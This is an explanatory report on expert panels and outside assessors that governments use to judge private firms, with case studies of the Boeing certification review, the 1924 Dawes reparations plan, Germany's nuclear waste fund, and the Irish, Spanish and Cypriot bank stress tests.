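# Government-convened expert panels that assess private firms and write technical schedules

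## What a government-convened expert panel is

A government-convened expert panel is a group of outside specialists whom a public authority appoints to answer a specific question about a private firm or an industry. The question may be how much the firm can pay, whether it would survive a severe recession, or how safely it operates. Governments appoint such panels because they often have to make decisions about a company that knows far more than they do, and the people best placed to inform them work for that company.

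The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but it relies on employees of Boeing and other manufacturers to do some of the quality review for it. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, critics in Congress said that managers had put undue pressure on those employees to approve the work (Fortune, 2024). The FAA could not have established whether this was true by asking the same employees again through the same managers.

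Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) present a similar difficulty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they know what data they used to train a system, what safety problems arose and how the system performed in internal tests, but they don't disclose much of this. A regulator may not even know which firms to ask. It needs facts such as how much computing power went into training to establish that a law covers a developer, but it can't compel the developer to disclose those facts until it has established that the law applies, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The problem is worst for systems that a company uses only in-house, because there are no outward signs of them. A panel can help a government judge a firm it has already identified, but it doesn't help the government find the firm.

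### Three features

In this report, an expert panel is a group that has a public mandate to assess a private firm or industry and whose members come from outside any firm it assesses.

The panel that reviewed Boeing between March 2023 and February 2024 is the clearest example. Congress set its mandate in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which ordered a review of every company to which the FAA delegates certification work on large airplanes. In practice, this meant Boeing's commercial airplane business. The panel's report, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, lists 24 seats, of which five went to FAA staff and only two to what the Act calls "independent experts". "Outside" therefore has to mean outside the assessed firm. Distance from the convening authority (the public body that orders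 the assessment) varies, and a definition that required complete distance would exclude this panel.

The third feature, assessing private firms, narrows the definition most. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a US law of 1972, covers any committee that the president, an agency or a statute sets up to obtain advice, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* mentions organ transplant practice as one subject, which is far from company assessment. The Dawes Committee of 1924, which judged what Germany could pay in reparations, is only a partial precedent because it had a public mandate and outside members but assessed a state.

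### Auditors, inspectors and other neighbours

A financial auditor starts from something the company has already stated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives assurance that stated information is accurate, that an organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. When Spain examined its banks in 2012, the country's four main audit firms reviewed how the banks had valued and classified their loans. The banks' accounts could not show how much capital each bank would need in a deep recession, which is the sort of question that goes to a panel. The distinction is less clear for AI, because *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors assess a developer's whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. Those auditors would still have a different mandate from a panel's, because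 they would belong to a market of private auditing bodies, whereas a panel exists to answer a question from a public authority.

A permanent inspectorate employs public officials who return to the same firm year after year. The FAA has one for Boeing, the Boeing Certification Management Office. A panel usually disbands after it reports. Under the 1972 Act, even a committee with continuing work loses its charter after two years unless the government justifies a renewal, according to the US General Services Administration's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Brochure*. A panel therefore knows the firm less well, but it can also report on the inspectorate. FAA employees told the Boeing panel that agency managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's own oversight team without consulting it, and the panel published this as a finding. An inspectorate would have trouble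 publishing that about itself. However, the manager of the Boeing office was a member of the panel.

Court-appointed experts help a judge manage a dispute. In 1996 the US judiciary agreed to fund a panel of scientists for Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling the pretrial stage of the mass litigation over silicone breast implants, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Neutral Science Panels*. After two years, the four scientists reported that the evidence had so far failed to show that the implants cause disease, according to California Healthline's *SILICONE IMPLANTS*. Under the federal rule, reproduced on the National Institute of Justice website, any party may question court-appointed experts under oath beforehand and cross-examine them in court. Members of a government panel seldom face such adversarial questioning.

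A panel starts work before anyone has agreed what the firm should do. A corporate monitor, by contrast, starts after a company has settled a case, and compares the company's conduct with terms that both sides have signed. For example, a bank that admits to laundering money might agree with prosecutors to accept an outside lawyer who checks for three years that it keeps its promises.

Scientific panels survey a field of knowledge. For instance, the task of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI is to synthesise existing research in annual reports (Oweke, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). This work does not require looking inside any particular company.

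### The design choices

Panels that look similar can differ in who convenes them, who selects the members, who funds the panel, what the members may see, who controls publication, and what legal force the findings have.

The convening authority sets the panel's question, and the members cannot change its scope. Congress asked the Boeing panel to assess the company's safety culture, its measures to put safety above other priorities and its fitness to exercise delegated powers, but did not direct it to investigate particular accidents. The members were weeks from finishing when a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in January 2024. They wrote that the quality problems that became public during their work had amplified their concerns, but they left others to determine the causes.

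Two bodies can share the job of selecting members. Congress set the categories of seat and the FAA chose the people, including six from labour unions, four from airlines and four from other manufacturers with delegated powers. The co-chairs came from the FAA and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. One member told the Senate Commerce Committee that they brought an "at-times unruly group" to a consensus report without dissent. The 1972 Act requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent, but the members of a balanced committee can still have a stake in its findings.

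The party that pays an expert need not be the one that selects the expert. Under *Rule 706* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the court appoints its own expert, and in most civil cases the parties pay that expert in whatever proportion the court directs. Similarly, in an assessed-party-pays arrangement, the firm under assessment pays the fee, whoever chooses the assessor.

Members' access to information depends on the firm's cooperation or on somebody's power to compel it. The members of the Boeing panel signed two non-disclosure agreements, one with the FAA and one with Boeing. They received more than 4,000 pages of company documents and took part in a programme of over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, which is extensive access for outsiders. But every request went through two contacts Boeing had named, and some interviewees said that the company's lawyers had briefed them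 beforehand. The agreements also kept the members from using assistants to go through the material. When the panel asked for figures on whether Boeing's efforts to protect its delegated certifiers were working, Boeing supplied none. The members concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the matter, which is a reasonable inference but weaker evidence than the figures would have been.

Whoever controls publication decides how much of what a panel learns reaches anyone else. The Boeing panel addressed its report to the FAA and committees of Congress, and the non-disclosure agreements barred it from including proprietary information. A common compromise is to let the firm read a draft and correct factual errors while the assessors make the final decisions about the text. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audits of AI companies.

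Most panels have no legal power to do more than advise. The Boeing panel could make recommendations and could "expect" the FAA to reinforce them "as appropriate". The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that the agency later agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were addressed to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both, and undertook to track each one to completion. Any compulsion came from the FAA's existing powers over Boeing. A panel's finding can also have consequences because a government has promised in advance to act on it, as was the case in Spain.

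### Findings and schedules

A panel can produce findings, which state what is true of the firm on a given date, and a technical schedule, which states what should be done by when and what happens if somebody misses a deadline.

Spain published both a finding and a schedule on 28 September 2012. The Ministerio de Economía y Competitividad's *Results of the Independent Evaluation of the Spanish Banking Sector* (2012) found that the banks with shortfalls would together need €53.7 billion of additional capital in a severe recession, after tax effects and planned mergers. Under the terms of Spain's European rescue loan, the schedule required these banks to submit plans in October. A bank had until 30 June 2013 to raise the money privately if it was able to do so and its shortfall was less than 2% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets weighted by how risky they are). If it missed that deadline,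 the state would put in the capital and the bank would have to restructure.

No one could have derived the second document from the first. The ministry warned that €53.7 billion was not the amount taxpayers would have to pay, because banks might sell businesses, find private investors or make holders of certain debts absorb losses. A schedule depends on what other people will do later, such as whether investors buy the shares, whether the European Commission approves a plan in time and whether managers carry it through, whereas a finding rests on existing evidence. An accurate estimate of a shortfall can therefore accompany a timetable that no bank can meet. If the estimate is too low, a bank can raise the full amount by the deadline and still collapse.

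The Boeing panel made 27 findings and left the schedule to the company, giving it six months to draw up an action plan with milestones and share it with the FAA. The panel's own report gave some reason to worry about this arrangement. Boeing had already shown the members a roadmap for improving its safety management and its delegated certification work, but the changes were still incomplete and some existed mainly on paper. For example, Boeing had assigned new supervisors to the engineers who certify on the FAA's behalf, but some of those engineers reported having little or no contact with the new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. A schedule that tracked only the formal reorganisation would have marked this change as complete. The panel was about to disband and could do little more than ask the FAA to form a team to review Boeing's plan and check progress regularly.

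Findings also go out of date, and so do schedules based on them. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion about a frontier AI system, meaning one at or near the highest current capability, could become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Findings about a refinery or an aircraft factory presumably stay accurate for longer.

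### Two borderline cases

Spain used consultancies and official committees instead of an ordinary expert panel. The cabinet instructed the economy ministry to obtain an outside analysis, and the central bank, the Banco de España, hired two consultancies, Roland Berger and Oliver Wyman, to estimate the needs of the banking system as a whole. Oliver Wyman then assessed the banks individually. The exercise had a public mandate and covered private firms, 14 banking groups with around 90% of the system's assets. Its membership makes it a doubtful example of a panel. A consultancy is outside the banks, but it works for a client and answers as a company, whereas panel members answer under their own names. The authorities partly made up for this with two expert committees of officials from European institutions and the International Monetary Fund. Staff of the European Central Bank sat on both, according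 to the ECB (2012). Together, the hired firm and the committees did a panel's job, and the case is useful evidence about method. It is weaker evidence about how independent specialists behave, since the people who made the estimates were working under contract.

The panel on BP's US refineries fails for a different reason, which is that it lacked a public mandate. After an explosion in Texas City killed 15 workers, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) urged BP to commission and fund an independent review. The CSB (2005) specified an external chair, labour representation and experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear energy. BP complied. The panel's 11 members let the company comment on the facts in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007), but took sole responsibility for the text. On paper, their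 independence compares well with that of the Boeing panel, whose members included the regulator's own staff. But the CSB issues no fines and could only recommend the review, so it depended on BP's agreement. The CSB later accurately described the panel as "formed and funded by BP".

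## How much a debtor or a firm can pay

A debtor's capacity to pay is the amount it can pay over time while still covering its necessary costs. This is different from both the debt and the debtor's offer. A contract, court or treaty sets the debt, while the offer depends on how well the debtor thinks it can bargain. A company that owes €10 billion and offers €2 billion might be able to pay €4 billion over ten years, but that amount can't be worked out from the debt and the offer.

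All three amounts came up in the dispute over Germany's reparations after the First World War. In May 1921, the Allies set the liability at 132 billion gold marks (marks at their pre-war value in gold), or about $33 billion. *Reparations revisited* (Yee, 2019) puts the more realistic debt at 50 billion, because the other 82 billion consisted of bonds that would bear no interest until Germany had paid off the rest. In June 1923, the German government offered a charge of 10 billion on the country's businesses and farms. In 1924, a committee of experts under the American banker Charles Dawes tried to estimate how much Germany could raise in a given year, which neither the liability nor the offer showed.

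The debtor was a state, which, unlike a firm, can raise taxes and print money. The private element in the committee's plan was a charge of 5 billion gold marks on German industry.

### Why the governments called in experts

By 1921, Germany and the Allies disagreed about how much Germany had already paid. That March, Germany claimed to have delivered the 20 billion gold marks the peace treaty required by May. The Reparation Commission, the Allied body in charge of collecting the debt, called the German figures grossly inflated and demanded billions more, according to the chronology in *The reparation problem, 1918-1924*. Germany asked for a mixed commission to value the payments, then missed the next instalment, and the Reparation Commission declared it in default.

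After Germany defaulted again in late 1922, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, its industrial heartland, but force did not settle the matter either. The occupation damaged the economy the creditors wanted to collect from. As Yee recounts, Germany's statistical office concluded that the crisis had reduced the country's capacity to pay, and by the summer of 1923 prices were more than doubling each month.

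The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed an alternative in December 1922. He wanted people of standing to report on what Germany ought to pay. Their report would not bind any government, but he hoped it would correct public misconceptions. This account comes from *The Dawes Plan in the Making* (1925) by Rufus Dawes, who was not a detached witness, since he ran the American staff and his brother chaired the Dawes Committee. Nearly a year later, according to Time's *REPARATIONS*, the French premier Raymond Poincaré suggested two expert committees. The Reparation Commission created them on 30 November 1923. It asked the first, the Dawes Committee, how to balance Germany's budget and stabilise its currency, and the second to estimate how much capital Germans had moved abroad.

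The Dawes Committee had ten members, two each from Britain, France, Belgium, Italy and the United States, and none from Germany. Each government suggested names and the Reparation Commission sent the invitations. The members served without salaries, and the Commission covered their expenses, although the Americans paid their own, according to Rufus Dawes. Nine years of war and its aftermath had given most of these countries a strong interest in a high figure, but they also had reason to want one that Germany would meet.

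The committee started work in Paris in January 1924, spent a fortnight questioning officials, employers and union representatives in Berlin, and reported unanimously on 9 April. The *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1924) reprinted the report in full. The members reasoned that they couldn't balance a budget without knowing how much of it would go on reparations, so they set annual payments. They declined to say how many years the payments should last, because that would have amounted to fixing a new total debt, which was outside their mandate.

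Their test for the annual amount was roughly:

capacity to pay = maximum revenue − minimum necessary spending

The committee rejected the idea that Germany could first meet all its domestic wishes and then hand over whatever it was willing to spare. But subtracting necessary domestic spending from the tax Germany could raise requires judgement about both amounts. To decide how much tax Germans could bear, the committee relied on a treaty principle that their burden should be at least as heavy as that of taxpayers in the Allied countries. That principle is partly a view about fairness, and a committee with a different view could have reached a different estimate of capacity from the same accounts.

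### What the railways could earn

The committee's most detailed estimate concerned the railways, which the German state owned and had been running at a loss since the armistice. Two specialists, Sir William Acworth and M. Leverve, examined the railways and concluded that they could yield about one billion gold marks a year. Their report, which the Federal Reserve Board printed as an annex, shows how they reached that figure.

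The specialists expected gross receipts of 4 billion marks. Before the war, the railways had spent 70 marks for every 100 they earned. The specialists allowed 80, mainly because coal, steel and other materials now cost more. That left 800 million in net revenue. A transport tax, which passengers and shippers paid as part of their fares and freight charges, would bring in another 227 million. As a check, the specialists compared the result with the 26 billion that Germany had invested in the system. Without the tax, the railways would have to earn only a little over 3% on that capital, less than British and American regulators considered reasonable.

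The specialists also reviewed the railway administration's own budget for 1924, which forecast a surplus of 150 million. They accepted its spending figures but not its receipts. They raised the forecast for passenger income from 850 million to 1.1 billion because most fares had gone up since officials drew up the budget. They raised the forecast for freight income from 2.7 billion to 2.97 billion because they thought the government was cutting freight rates without good reason. These two changes increased the surplus to 670 million, and the transport tax brought the total to 946 million.

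The fare correction only reflected more recent information, but the freight correction was a judgement about policy, since Germany was keeping rates low to help its industry and exports. A debtor's accounts can accurately record what it earns under its present choices and still be a poor guide to what it could earn under others. To estimate potential earnings, an assessor has to say which choices the debtor ought to change, and the debtor will probably object that this goes beyond accounting.

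The specialists expected net revenue, before the transport tax, to rise from 400 million in the first year to 550 million in the second, 700 to 750 million in the third and fourth, and 800 million after that. The committee charged the railways less in every year, starting at 330 million and rising to 465 million, 550 million and then 660 million. It was less cautious about the transport tax, counting on 290 million from the third year. The specialists' two estimates for 1924 were 227 million and 276 million, so the committee was relying on traffic or rates to rise.

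The committee also adopted the specialists' main recommendation, to take the railways out of government hands. Acworth and Leverve doubted that any German management would charge commercial rates without constant outside pressure. The committee therefore proposed a company with 18 directors. The German government and private shareholders would choose nine, and a trustee for the bondholders would choose the other nine, of whom five could be German.

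### From 1 billion to 2.5 billion a year

Payments were to start at 1 billion gold marks, most of it from a foreign loan, and reach a standard rate of 2.5 billion in the fifth year. The table, in millions of gold marks, follows the report's breakdown as the Federal Reserve Board reprinted it.

| Year of the plan | Foreign loan | Railway bonds | Transport tax | Industrial debentures | German budget | Total |
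|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 200 | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| Second | – | 595 | 250 | 125 | 250 | 1,220 |
| Third | – | 550 | 290 | 250 | 110 | 1,200 |
| Fourth | – | 660 | 290 | 300 | 500 | 1,750 |
| Fifth and later | – | 660 | 290 | 300 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

The second-year railway payment included 130 million of interest carried over from the first. The 250 million from the budget that year was to come from selling shares in the new railway company, since the committee thought ordinary taxes could not safely contribute anything until the third year. To allow for error in the third and fourth years, the committee let the payment change if the yield of certain taxes rose above or fell below a set level. The change would be a third of the difference, up to 250 million.

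The railway bonds and industrial debentures (long-term bonds that creditors would hold as claims on industry) worked in the same way. The debtor paid 5% interest and put 1% a year into a sinking fund, which is money for repaying the principal. The annual cost at the full rate was therefore:

- railway bonds: 11 billion × 6% = 660 million
- industrial debentures: 5 billion × 6% = 300 million

Together these came to 960 million, or 38.4% of the standard payment of 2.5 billion. The debentures covered 12%. A borrower that keeps paying 6% of the original sum a year, and uses the savings on interest to repay more of the principal, clears a debt of this kind in about 37 years.

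Industry paid nothing in the first year, 2.5% interest in the second and 5% in the third, and the sinking fund began in the fourth. The committee justified the charge by arguing that inflation had wiped out most of the companies' old debts, which they had repaid in nearly worthless currency. The charge of 5 billion was less than they had owed before the war and half of what the German government had offered in 1923, although that offer had also covered agriculture, trade and banking.

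This assessment was much rougher than the one for the railways. The committee acknowledged that inflation had also caused many firms losses, but said it did not need to estimate the total gains and losses. It did not work out what any individual company could afford, and left the German government to distribute the burden fairly. A sector may be able to pay 300 million a year even if some of its firms cannot pay their share. The Dawes plan is therefore better evidence on how to assess one large enterprise, the railways, than on how to assess private industry.

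### Paying in marks and paying abroad

Germany could raise 2.5 billion marks in taxes and still be unable to convert them into pounds and francs. It needed to earn foreign currency, because selling large quantities of marks to buy it would have driven down the mark's exchange rate. The committee thought earlier estimates of Germany's capacity to pay had varied so much partly because some people measured what it could collect at home and others what it could send abroad.

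The committee treated Germany's budget surplus and its trade balance separately. An expert could estimate the surplus within reasonable limits, because a single government decides on taxes and spending. The trade balance depended on the decisions of many merchants and manufacturers, and the committee did not try to forecast it. Germany's obligation ended when it paid marks into an account at its central bank. A transfer committee, consisting of the agent for reparation payments and five financial specialists from Allied and associated countries, would then convert as much of the money as it could without destabilizing the mark.

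Money that the transfer committee could not convert would stay in Germany. The central bank could lend out the first 2 billion for short periods, and the committee would put anything beyond that into German bonds and loans. Once the account reached 5 billion, Germany's payments would fall to the amount leaving it. If Germany paid in 2.5 billion a year and the committee could convert only 1.5 billion, the account would grow by 1 billion a year, and after five years Germany's payment would drop to 1.5 billion. The railways and industry would go on paying their 960 million, and the whole reduction would be in the payments from the budget and the transport tax. The committee could let the account grow past 5 billion only if it found that the government or private financiers were deliberately obstructing transfers.

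The arrangement moved the risk of an inaccurate trade forecast from the debtor to its creditors. The committee conceded in its report that the arrangement would cause difficulties "of a novel character", but thought the alternatives worse. The Allies would not have accepted a sum low enough to be certainly transferable, and a sum set without regard to trade would have led to another currency crisis.

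A second mechanism allowed for the possibility that the committee had underestimated Germany's recovery. From 1929–30, Germany would owe a supplement to the standard payment, based on a prosperity index. The index was the average percentage rise, compared with a base period, in six measures: foreign trade, government budgets, rail freight, population, coal use per head, and spending on sugar, tobacco, beer and alcohol. The committee rounded the average down to the nearest half per cent, so a rise of 11.35% would count as 11%. For the first five years the percentage applied to half of the standard payment, so an 11% rise would have cost Germany an extra 137.5 million. After that it applied to the full 2.5 billion, and the same rise would have cost 275 million.

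If the index fell below the base, Germany would still owe the standard payment of 2.5 billion and could only set the shortfall against later supplements. The committee preferred a formula to periodic negotiation because lenders needed to know that nobody would reopen the terms whenever Germany had a good year. Only a change in gold's purchasing power could either raise or lower the standard payment. If it changed by at least 10%, either side could ask for a corresponding adjustment.

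### Why the plan was replaced

All of these figures depended on Germany regaining economic control of its whole territory, including the Ruhr. The committee said that military occupation was outside its mandate, but its plan could not work unless the occupation changed. Yee argues from the advisers' papers that the advisers knew this and designed the financial reforms partly to give France a reason to leave. At a conference in London that summer, the new French premier, Édouard Herriot, agreed to evacuate the Ruhr within a year in return for the sale of 1.5 billion marks of railway bonds and Germany's acceptance of the schedule. On 13 October 1924, the Reparation Commission declared that Germany had met the preliminary conditions, including depositing the railway bonds and debentures with trustees, according to Reuters' *The Dawes Plan*.

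The plan lasted less than six years. *Allied Powers (1919- ). Reparation Commission*, the Online Books Page's catalogue of the commission's publications, lists reports on the plan's execution from 1 September 1924 to 17 May 1930. A new committee under Owen Young, an American industrialist who had sat on the first committee, produced a replacement on 7 June 1929. This was several months before the Wall Street crash of October 1929, so the crash can't explain why the governments had asked for the new report, although the website German History in Documents and Images, introducing its extracts from *The Dawes Plan (1924)*, places the change in the wake of the world economic crisis.

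The first plan's design is a more likely explanation. It had no end date and no total, and the experts who wrote it described it as a step towards a final agreement. The full payment of 2.5 billion was due in the fifth year, which began in September 1928, and Young's committee reported before that year ended. The economist Ernest Minor Patterson had predicted in 1924 that Germany would ask for easier terms as it recovered and its bargaining power grew. Hjalmar Schacht, the head of Germany's central bank, complained from the start that the plan left the total debt untouched. Historians whom Yee cites add that the continual outflow of capital became harder to sustain as the decade went on.

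The record is therefore little evidence of whether the committee had judged Germany's capacity correctly. The standard rate applied for less than two years. The prosperity index never added anything, because the first supplement was to be calculated after the end of 1929–30, and the plan was over by then. The payments Germany did make are also hard to interpret because, as the committee itself had warned, foreign loans could disguise a country's inability to earn what it had to send abroad.

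### Germany's nuclear operators

Ninety years later, Germany had to ask whether a few energy companies could pay for closing their nuclear power stations. The companies had to dismantle the stations and pay for storing the radioactive waste, some of it for longer than any company is likely to exist. They had recorded estimates of these future costs in their accounts, known as provisions, but had invested the money in their businesses rather than keeping it as cash. Taxpayers might therefore have to pay if a company failed.

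In 2015, the economy ministry commissioned the audit firm Warth & Klein Grant Thornton to examine the provisions. People called this a stress test, though it focused more on the assumptions behind very long-term costs than on an imagined recession of the kind used to test banks. The interest rate was one of the most important assumptions.

A company that must pay a cost *C* in *n* years, and can earn interest at a rate *r* until then, needs to have this much today:

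present value = C ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Suppose a company will have to pay €1 billion in 50 years to store its waste. At 4% interest, it needs to set aside €141 million now. At 2% it needs €372 million, and at 1% it needs €608 million. If the company sets aside €141 million and then earns only 2%, it will have about €379 million when the bill arrives, and somebody will have to pay the other €621 million.

The rate matters much less for costs that fall due soon. To pay a bill of €1 billion in ten years, the company needs €676 million today at 4% and €820 million at 2%. Rising costs counteract interest. If the 50-year job would cost €1 billion at today's prices but gets 2% more expensive every year, a company earning 4% needs €379 million today, slightly more than if it earned 2% and costs stayed flat. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company has applied the accounting rules correctly, but not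 that it has put aside enough. When Warth & Klein Grant Thornton varied the interest and cost assumptions, some results were below the companies' provisions and others far above them.

The government then turned to a commission on financing the nuclear exit, known by its German initials as the KFK. Three politicians from different parties chaired it, and its task was closer to designing a settlement than to auditing. In 2016, it recommended that the companies remain responsible for shutting down and dismantling the power stations, while the state took over the storage and final disposal of the waste. The companies would pay for the state's part through a public fund. Companies that added a risk premium to the basic sum would not have to cover any later increase in storage costs. The companies accepted, and in 2017 they paid the basic sum and the premium into the fund.

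Critics, especially environmental groups, objected that this capped the companies' liability. Previously, a company that had underestimated the cost of storage still owed the difference. Now the public owes it, and also bears the risk that the fund earns less than planned. The companies still pay for dismantling, which happens within a few decades, so a mistake about interest rates changes its cost relatively little. They paid a fixed sum to hand over final disposal, which lies so much further off that a small mistake can double the amount needed, as the present-value example shows.

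The argument for the settlement is that unlimited liability is worth only as much as the company can pay. The operators' conventional business was already under pressure, and a claim on a firm that has restructured or gone bankrupt by 2060 might bring in nothing. By taking cash early, the state protected itself against collecting much less later but gave up the chance of collecting more. Whether the premium was high enough to make this a good bargain depends mainly on the cost of a final repository, for which Germany has not yet chosen a site.

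## Whether a bank would survive a severe downturn

Germany took cash from its nuclear operators partly because it doubted that they would still be solvent when the bills came due. During the euro crisis, several governments had similar doubts about their banks and only a few months to resolve them. They needed to know how much capital a bank would have left after a bad recession and whether that would be enough to keep it open, which is a different question from a firm's capacity to pay.

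Bank supervisors normally judge whether a bank would survive a severe downturn, but in Ireland investors had stopped believing them. The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011) acknowledges that the Irish state had put large sums into its banks over two years and that investors still thought the banks had too little capital. Lenders were withdrawing money even though the government had guaranteed it. A new capital estimate from the same supervisors would probably not have changed investors' minds.

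In 2011, Ireland hired BlackRock Solutions, part of the US asset manager BlackRock, to estimate its banks' losses. In 2012, Spain hired Oliver Wyman and Cyprus hired the US bond investor PIMCO, which reported in early 2013. The firms worked as contractors under official oversight, and none of the three exercises was a commission in the strict sense. In Ireland and Cyprus, officials also chose the recession scenario for the test and how much capital a bank had to keep.

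### How a stress test works

A stress test starts with a scenario, such as two years of falling output, rising unemployment and falling house prices. The assessor estimates what share of the bank's loans would default in that scenario, and how much the bank would lose on each default. A bank that has lent €200,000 on a house loses only €50,000 if the borrower stops paying and it can sell the house for €150,000. The assessor then adds the bank's expected income to its starting capital, subtracts the losses, and compares the result with the required minimum, which is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets.

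Suppose a bank has loans of 100, capital of 8 and risk-weighted assets of 60. In the scenario, 12% of the loans default, the bank loses half the value of each, and it earns 1. The required ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets is 6%.

- Loan losses: 100 × 12% × 50% = 6
- Remaining capital: 8 + 1 − 6 = 3
- Required capital: 60 × 6% = 3.6
- Shortfall: 3.6 − 3 = 0.6

This bank is still solvent but fails the test. If it lost 40% of each defaulted loan instead of 50%, its losses would be 4.8 and it would pass with 0.6 to spare. If the required ratio were 9%, the shortfall would be 2.4, even though its loans would be no worse.

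Real banks have usually set some money aside for bad loans already. The assessor adds these provisions to the starting capital, because otherwise the test would count the same losses twice.

### Ireland, 2011

The Irish test was a condition of the €85 billion rescue that Ireland agreed with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in November 2010, according to European Sources Online (2011). The central bank chose BlackRock for its reputation in the markets and its experience of similar work abroad, and gave it three months to examine the loans of four banks. It didn't let BlackRock see the banks' own loss estimates, and it hired the Boston Consulting Group to challenge BlackRock's work. A separate report covered Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide, two failed lenders whose loans the state was winding down.

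The central bank agreed the scenario with Ireland's lenders. In it, output would fall by 1.6% in 2011 and hardly grow in 2012, unemployment would reach 15.8%, and house prices would drop by about another third over two years.

The calculation followed the same steps as the example. The banks began with €13.3 billion of core Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, and €9.9 billion of provisions. They would earn €3.9 billion over three years and had raised another €3.5 billion since the end of 2010. That gave them €30.6 billion to absorb losses of €40.9 billion, so their capital would fall to €10.3 billion below zero. They needed €8.4 billion of capital to meet the 6% requirement, which made the shortfall €18.7 billion. The central bank added a buffer of €5.3 billion, mainly for losses after 2013, and told the banks to raise €24 billion.

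Much of the €40.9 billion in losses was not BlackRock's estimate. It included €13.2 billion that the banks would lose by selling loans to shrink, as officials wanted. The central bank derived the other €27.7 billion from BlackRock's work. BlackRock had projected losses of €40.1 billion over the life of the loans the banks were keeping, and the central bank counted only the 69% that came from loans defaulting by the end of 2013.

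The banks' own forecast for the same scenario was €22.2 billion. The figure based on BlackRock's work was higher for mortgages (€9.5 billion against €6.3 billion) and commercial property (€8.9 billion against €5.8 billion), but lower for other business lending (€6.7 billion against €7.9 billion).

The disagreement about mortgages was partly about how Irish lenders would behave. The banks thought repayments depended mainly on employment and would recover when people found work. BlackRock gave more weight to the size of the loan relative to the house's value. It had no good Irish data on repossessions, so it assumed that Irish lenders would come to repossess homes about as often as British lenders did. The railway specialists made a similar choice in 1924 when they assumed higher freight rates than Germany was charging. In the past, Ireland had seen fewer repossessions and smaller losses in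 a downturn than other countries, but the central bank deliberately excluded that experience from the estimate.

The obvious objection is that the test was too severe. Patrick Honohan, the central bank's governor, said in *Remarks by Governor Honohan at the Publication of Capital and Liquidity Results* that the bank's own economic forecasts were much more optimistic than the scenario. A high estimate may persuade investors, but it also means that a state already borrowing from the IMF has to find capital that its banks may never use.

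The banks' later losses don't show whether BlackRock was too pessimistic. The government told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2012) that BlackRock estimated losses the banks might suffer in future and assumed many repossessions, whereas the banks' accounts followed accounting rules and recorded only losses that had already occurred. Low losses in the accounts could mean that borrowers were doing better than BlackRock expected, or that the banks were slow to act on bad loans. The Central Bank of Ireland's *PCAR 2011 Review* looked back at the exercise, but largely stopped at June 2012, halfway through the three-year period.

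### Spain, 2012

Spain's government ordered the system-wide estimate in May 2012. On 9 June, it secured a European financing package of up to €100 billion, with an external check on the banks as a key condition, according to Euromoney's *Spanish banks face up to €62 billion capital shortfall*. Roland Berger and Oliver Wyman published their estimates on 21 June, and the highest was a capital shortfall of €62 billion.

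Oliver Wyman's bank-by-bank test, which used the audit firms' review of the loans, found in September that seven of the 14 groups were short of capital. The total shortfall was €59.3 billion, or €53.7 billion after mergers and tax effects. The €59.3 billion figure was close to the top of the June range, but it only weakly confirms the June result because Oliver Wyman had worked on both.

Euromoney reported some surprise that the Banco de España hadn't hired BlackRock, and explained that people thought the firm had a conflict of interest because it was expected to buy distressed assets from Spanish banks. It also reported political pressure to include a German firm, and Roland Berger was German. The choice of firms therefore had to satisfy the countries lending the money as well as the investors who would read the results.

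Banco de España's *Financial Stability Report* (2012) describes the scenario as very adverse and correspondingly unlikely. *Some preliminary thoughts on the stress tests for Spanish banks* (2012), by the think tank Open Europe, disputes that severity and objects to "lots of optimistic assumptions". By contrast, the *Press Release on the stress test conducted on Spanish banking groups* from AEB, the Spanish bankers' association, declares that the exercise should "definitively and indisputably" clear up doubts about the system. AEB's members had good reason to say so, since the test had just found half of the groups sound.

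The amount of state aid is a poor measure of whether Oliver Wyman was right, because banks could raise some of the capital themselves. On the day of the results, a deputy finance minister told journalists that Spain might request around €40 billion. Banks that took aid also had to transfer troubled assets to a new asset management company, according to the prime minister's office (La Moncloa, *Oliver Wyman estimates the Spanish banking system's capital needs*, 2012). Any later losses on those assets would not appear in the banks' accounts, so comparing the forecast with the accounts would make the forecast look too pessimistic.

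### Cyprus, 2013

Cyprus requested a rescue in June 2012. Its banks had lent heavily in Greece and lost about three quarters of the face value of their Greek government bonds. A steering committee of Cypriot and European authorities, with the IMF as an observer, oversaw an outside review of the banks. PIMCO carried out the review under a contract with the Central Bank of Cyprus, using economic scenarios supplied by the committee. BlackRock had offered to do the work for about €9 million, around half of PIMCO's winning bid, according to the Cyprus Mail journalist Jean Christou.

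PIMCO's *Independent Due Diligence of the Banking System of Cyprus* (2013), which covers 22 institutions with about 73% of the system's assets, shows what an outsider can add to a supervisor's figures. The central bank did not count a loan as non-performing if the collateral fully covered it, even when the borrower was more than 90 days late. The banks had provisions for 57% of their bad loans by that definition, but only 36% if every loan more than 90 days late counted as bad. They were also reporting interest that borrowers had not paid, which grew from under 7% of their net interest income in 2010 to over 20% by mid-2012. The collateral was less useful than it looked, because forcing the sale of a property had historically taken 10 to 12 years.

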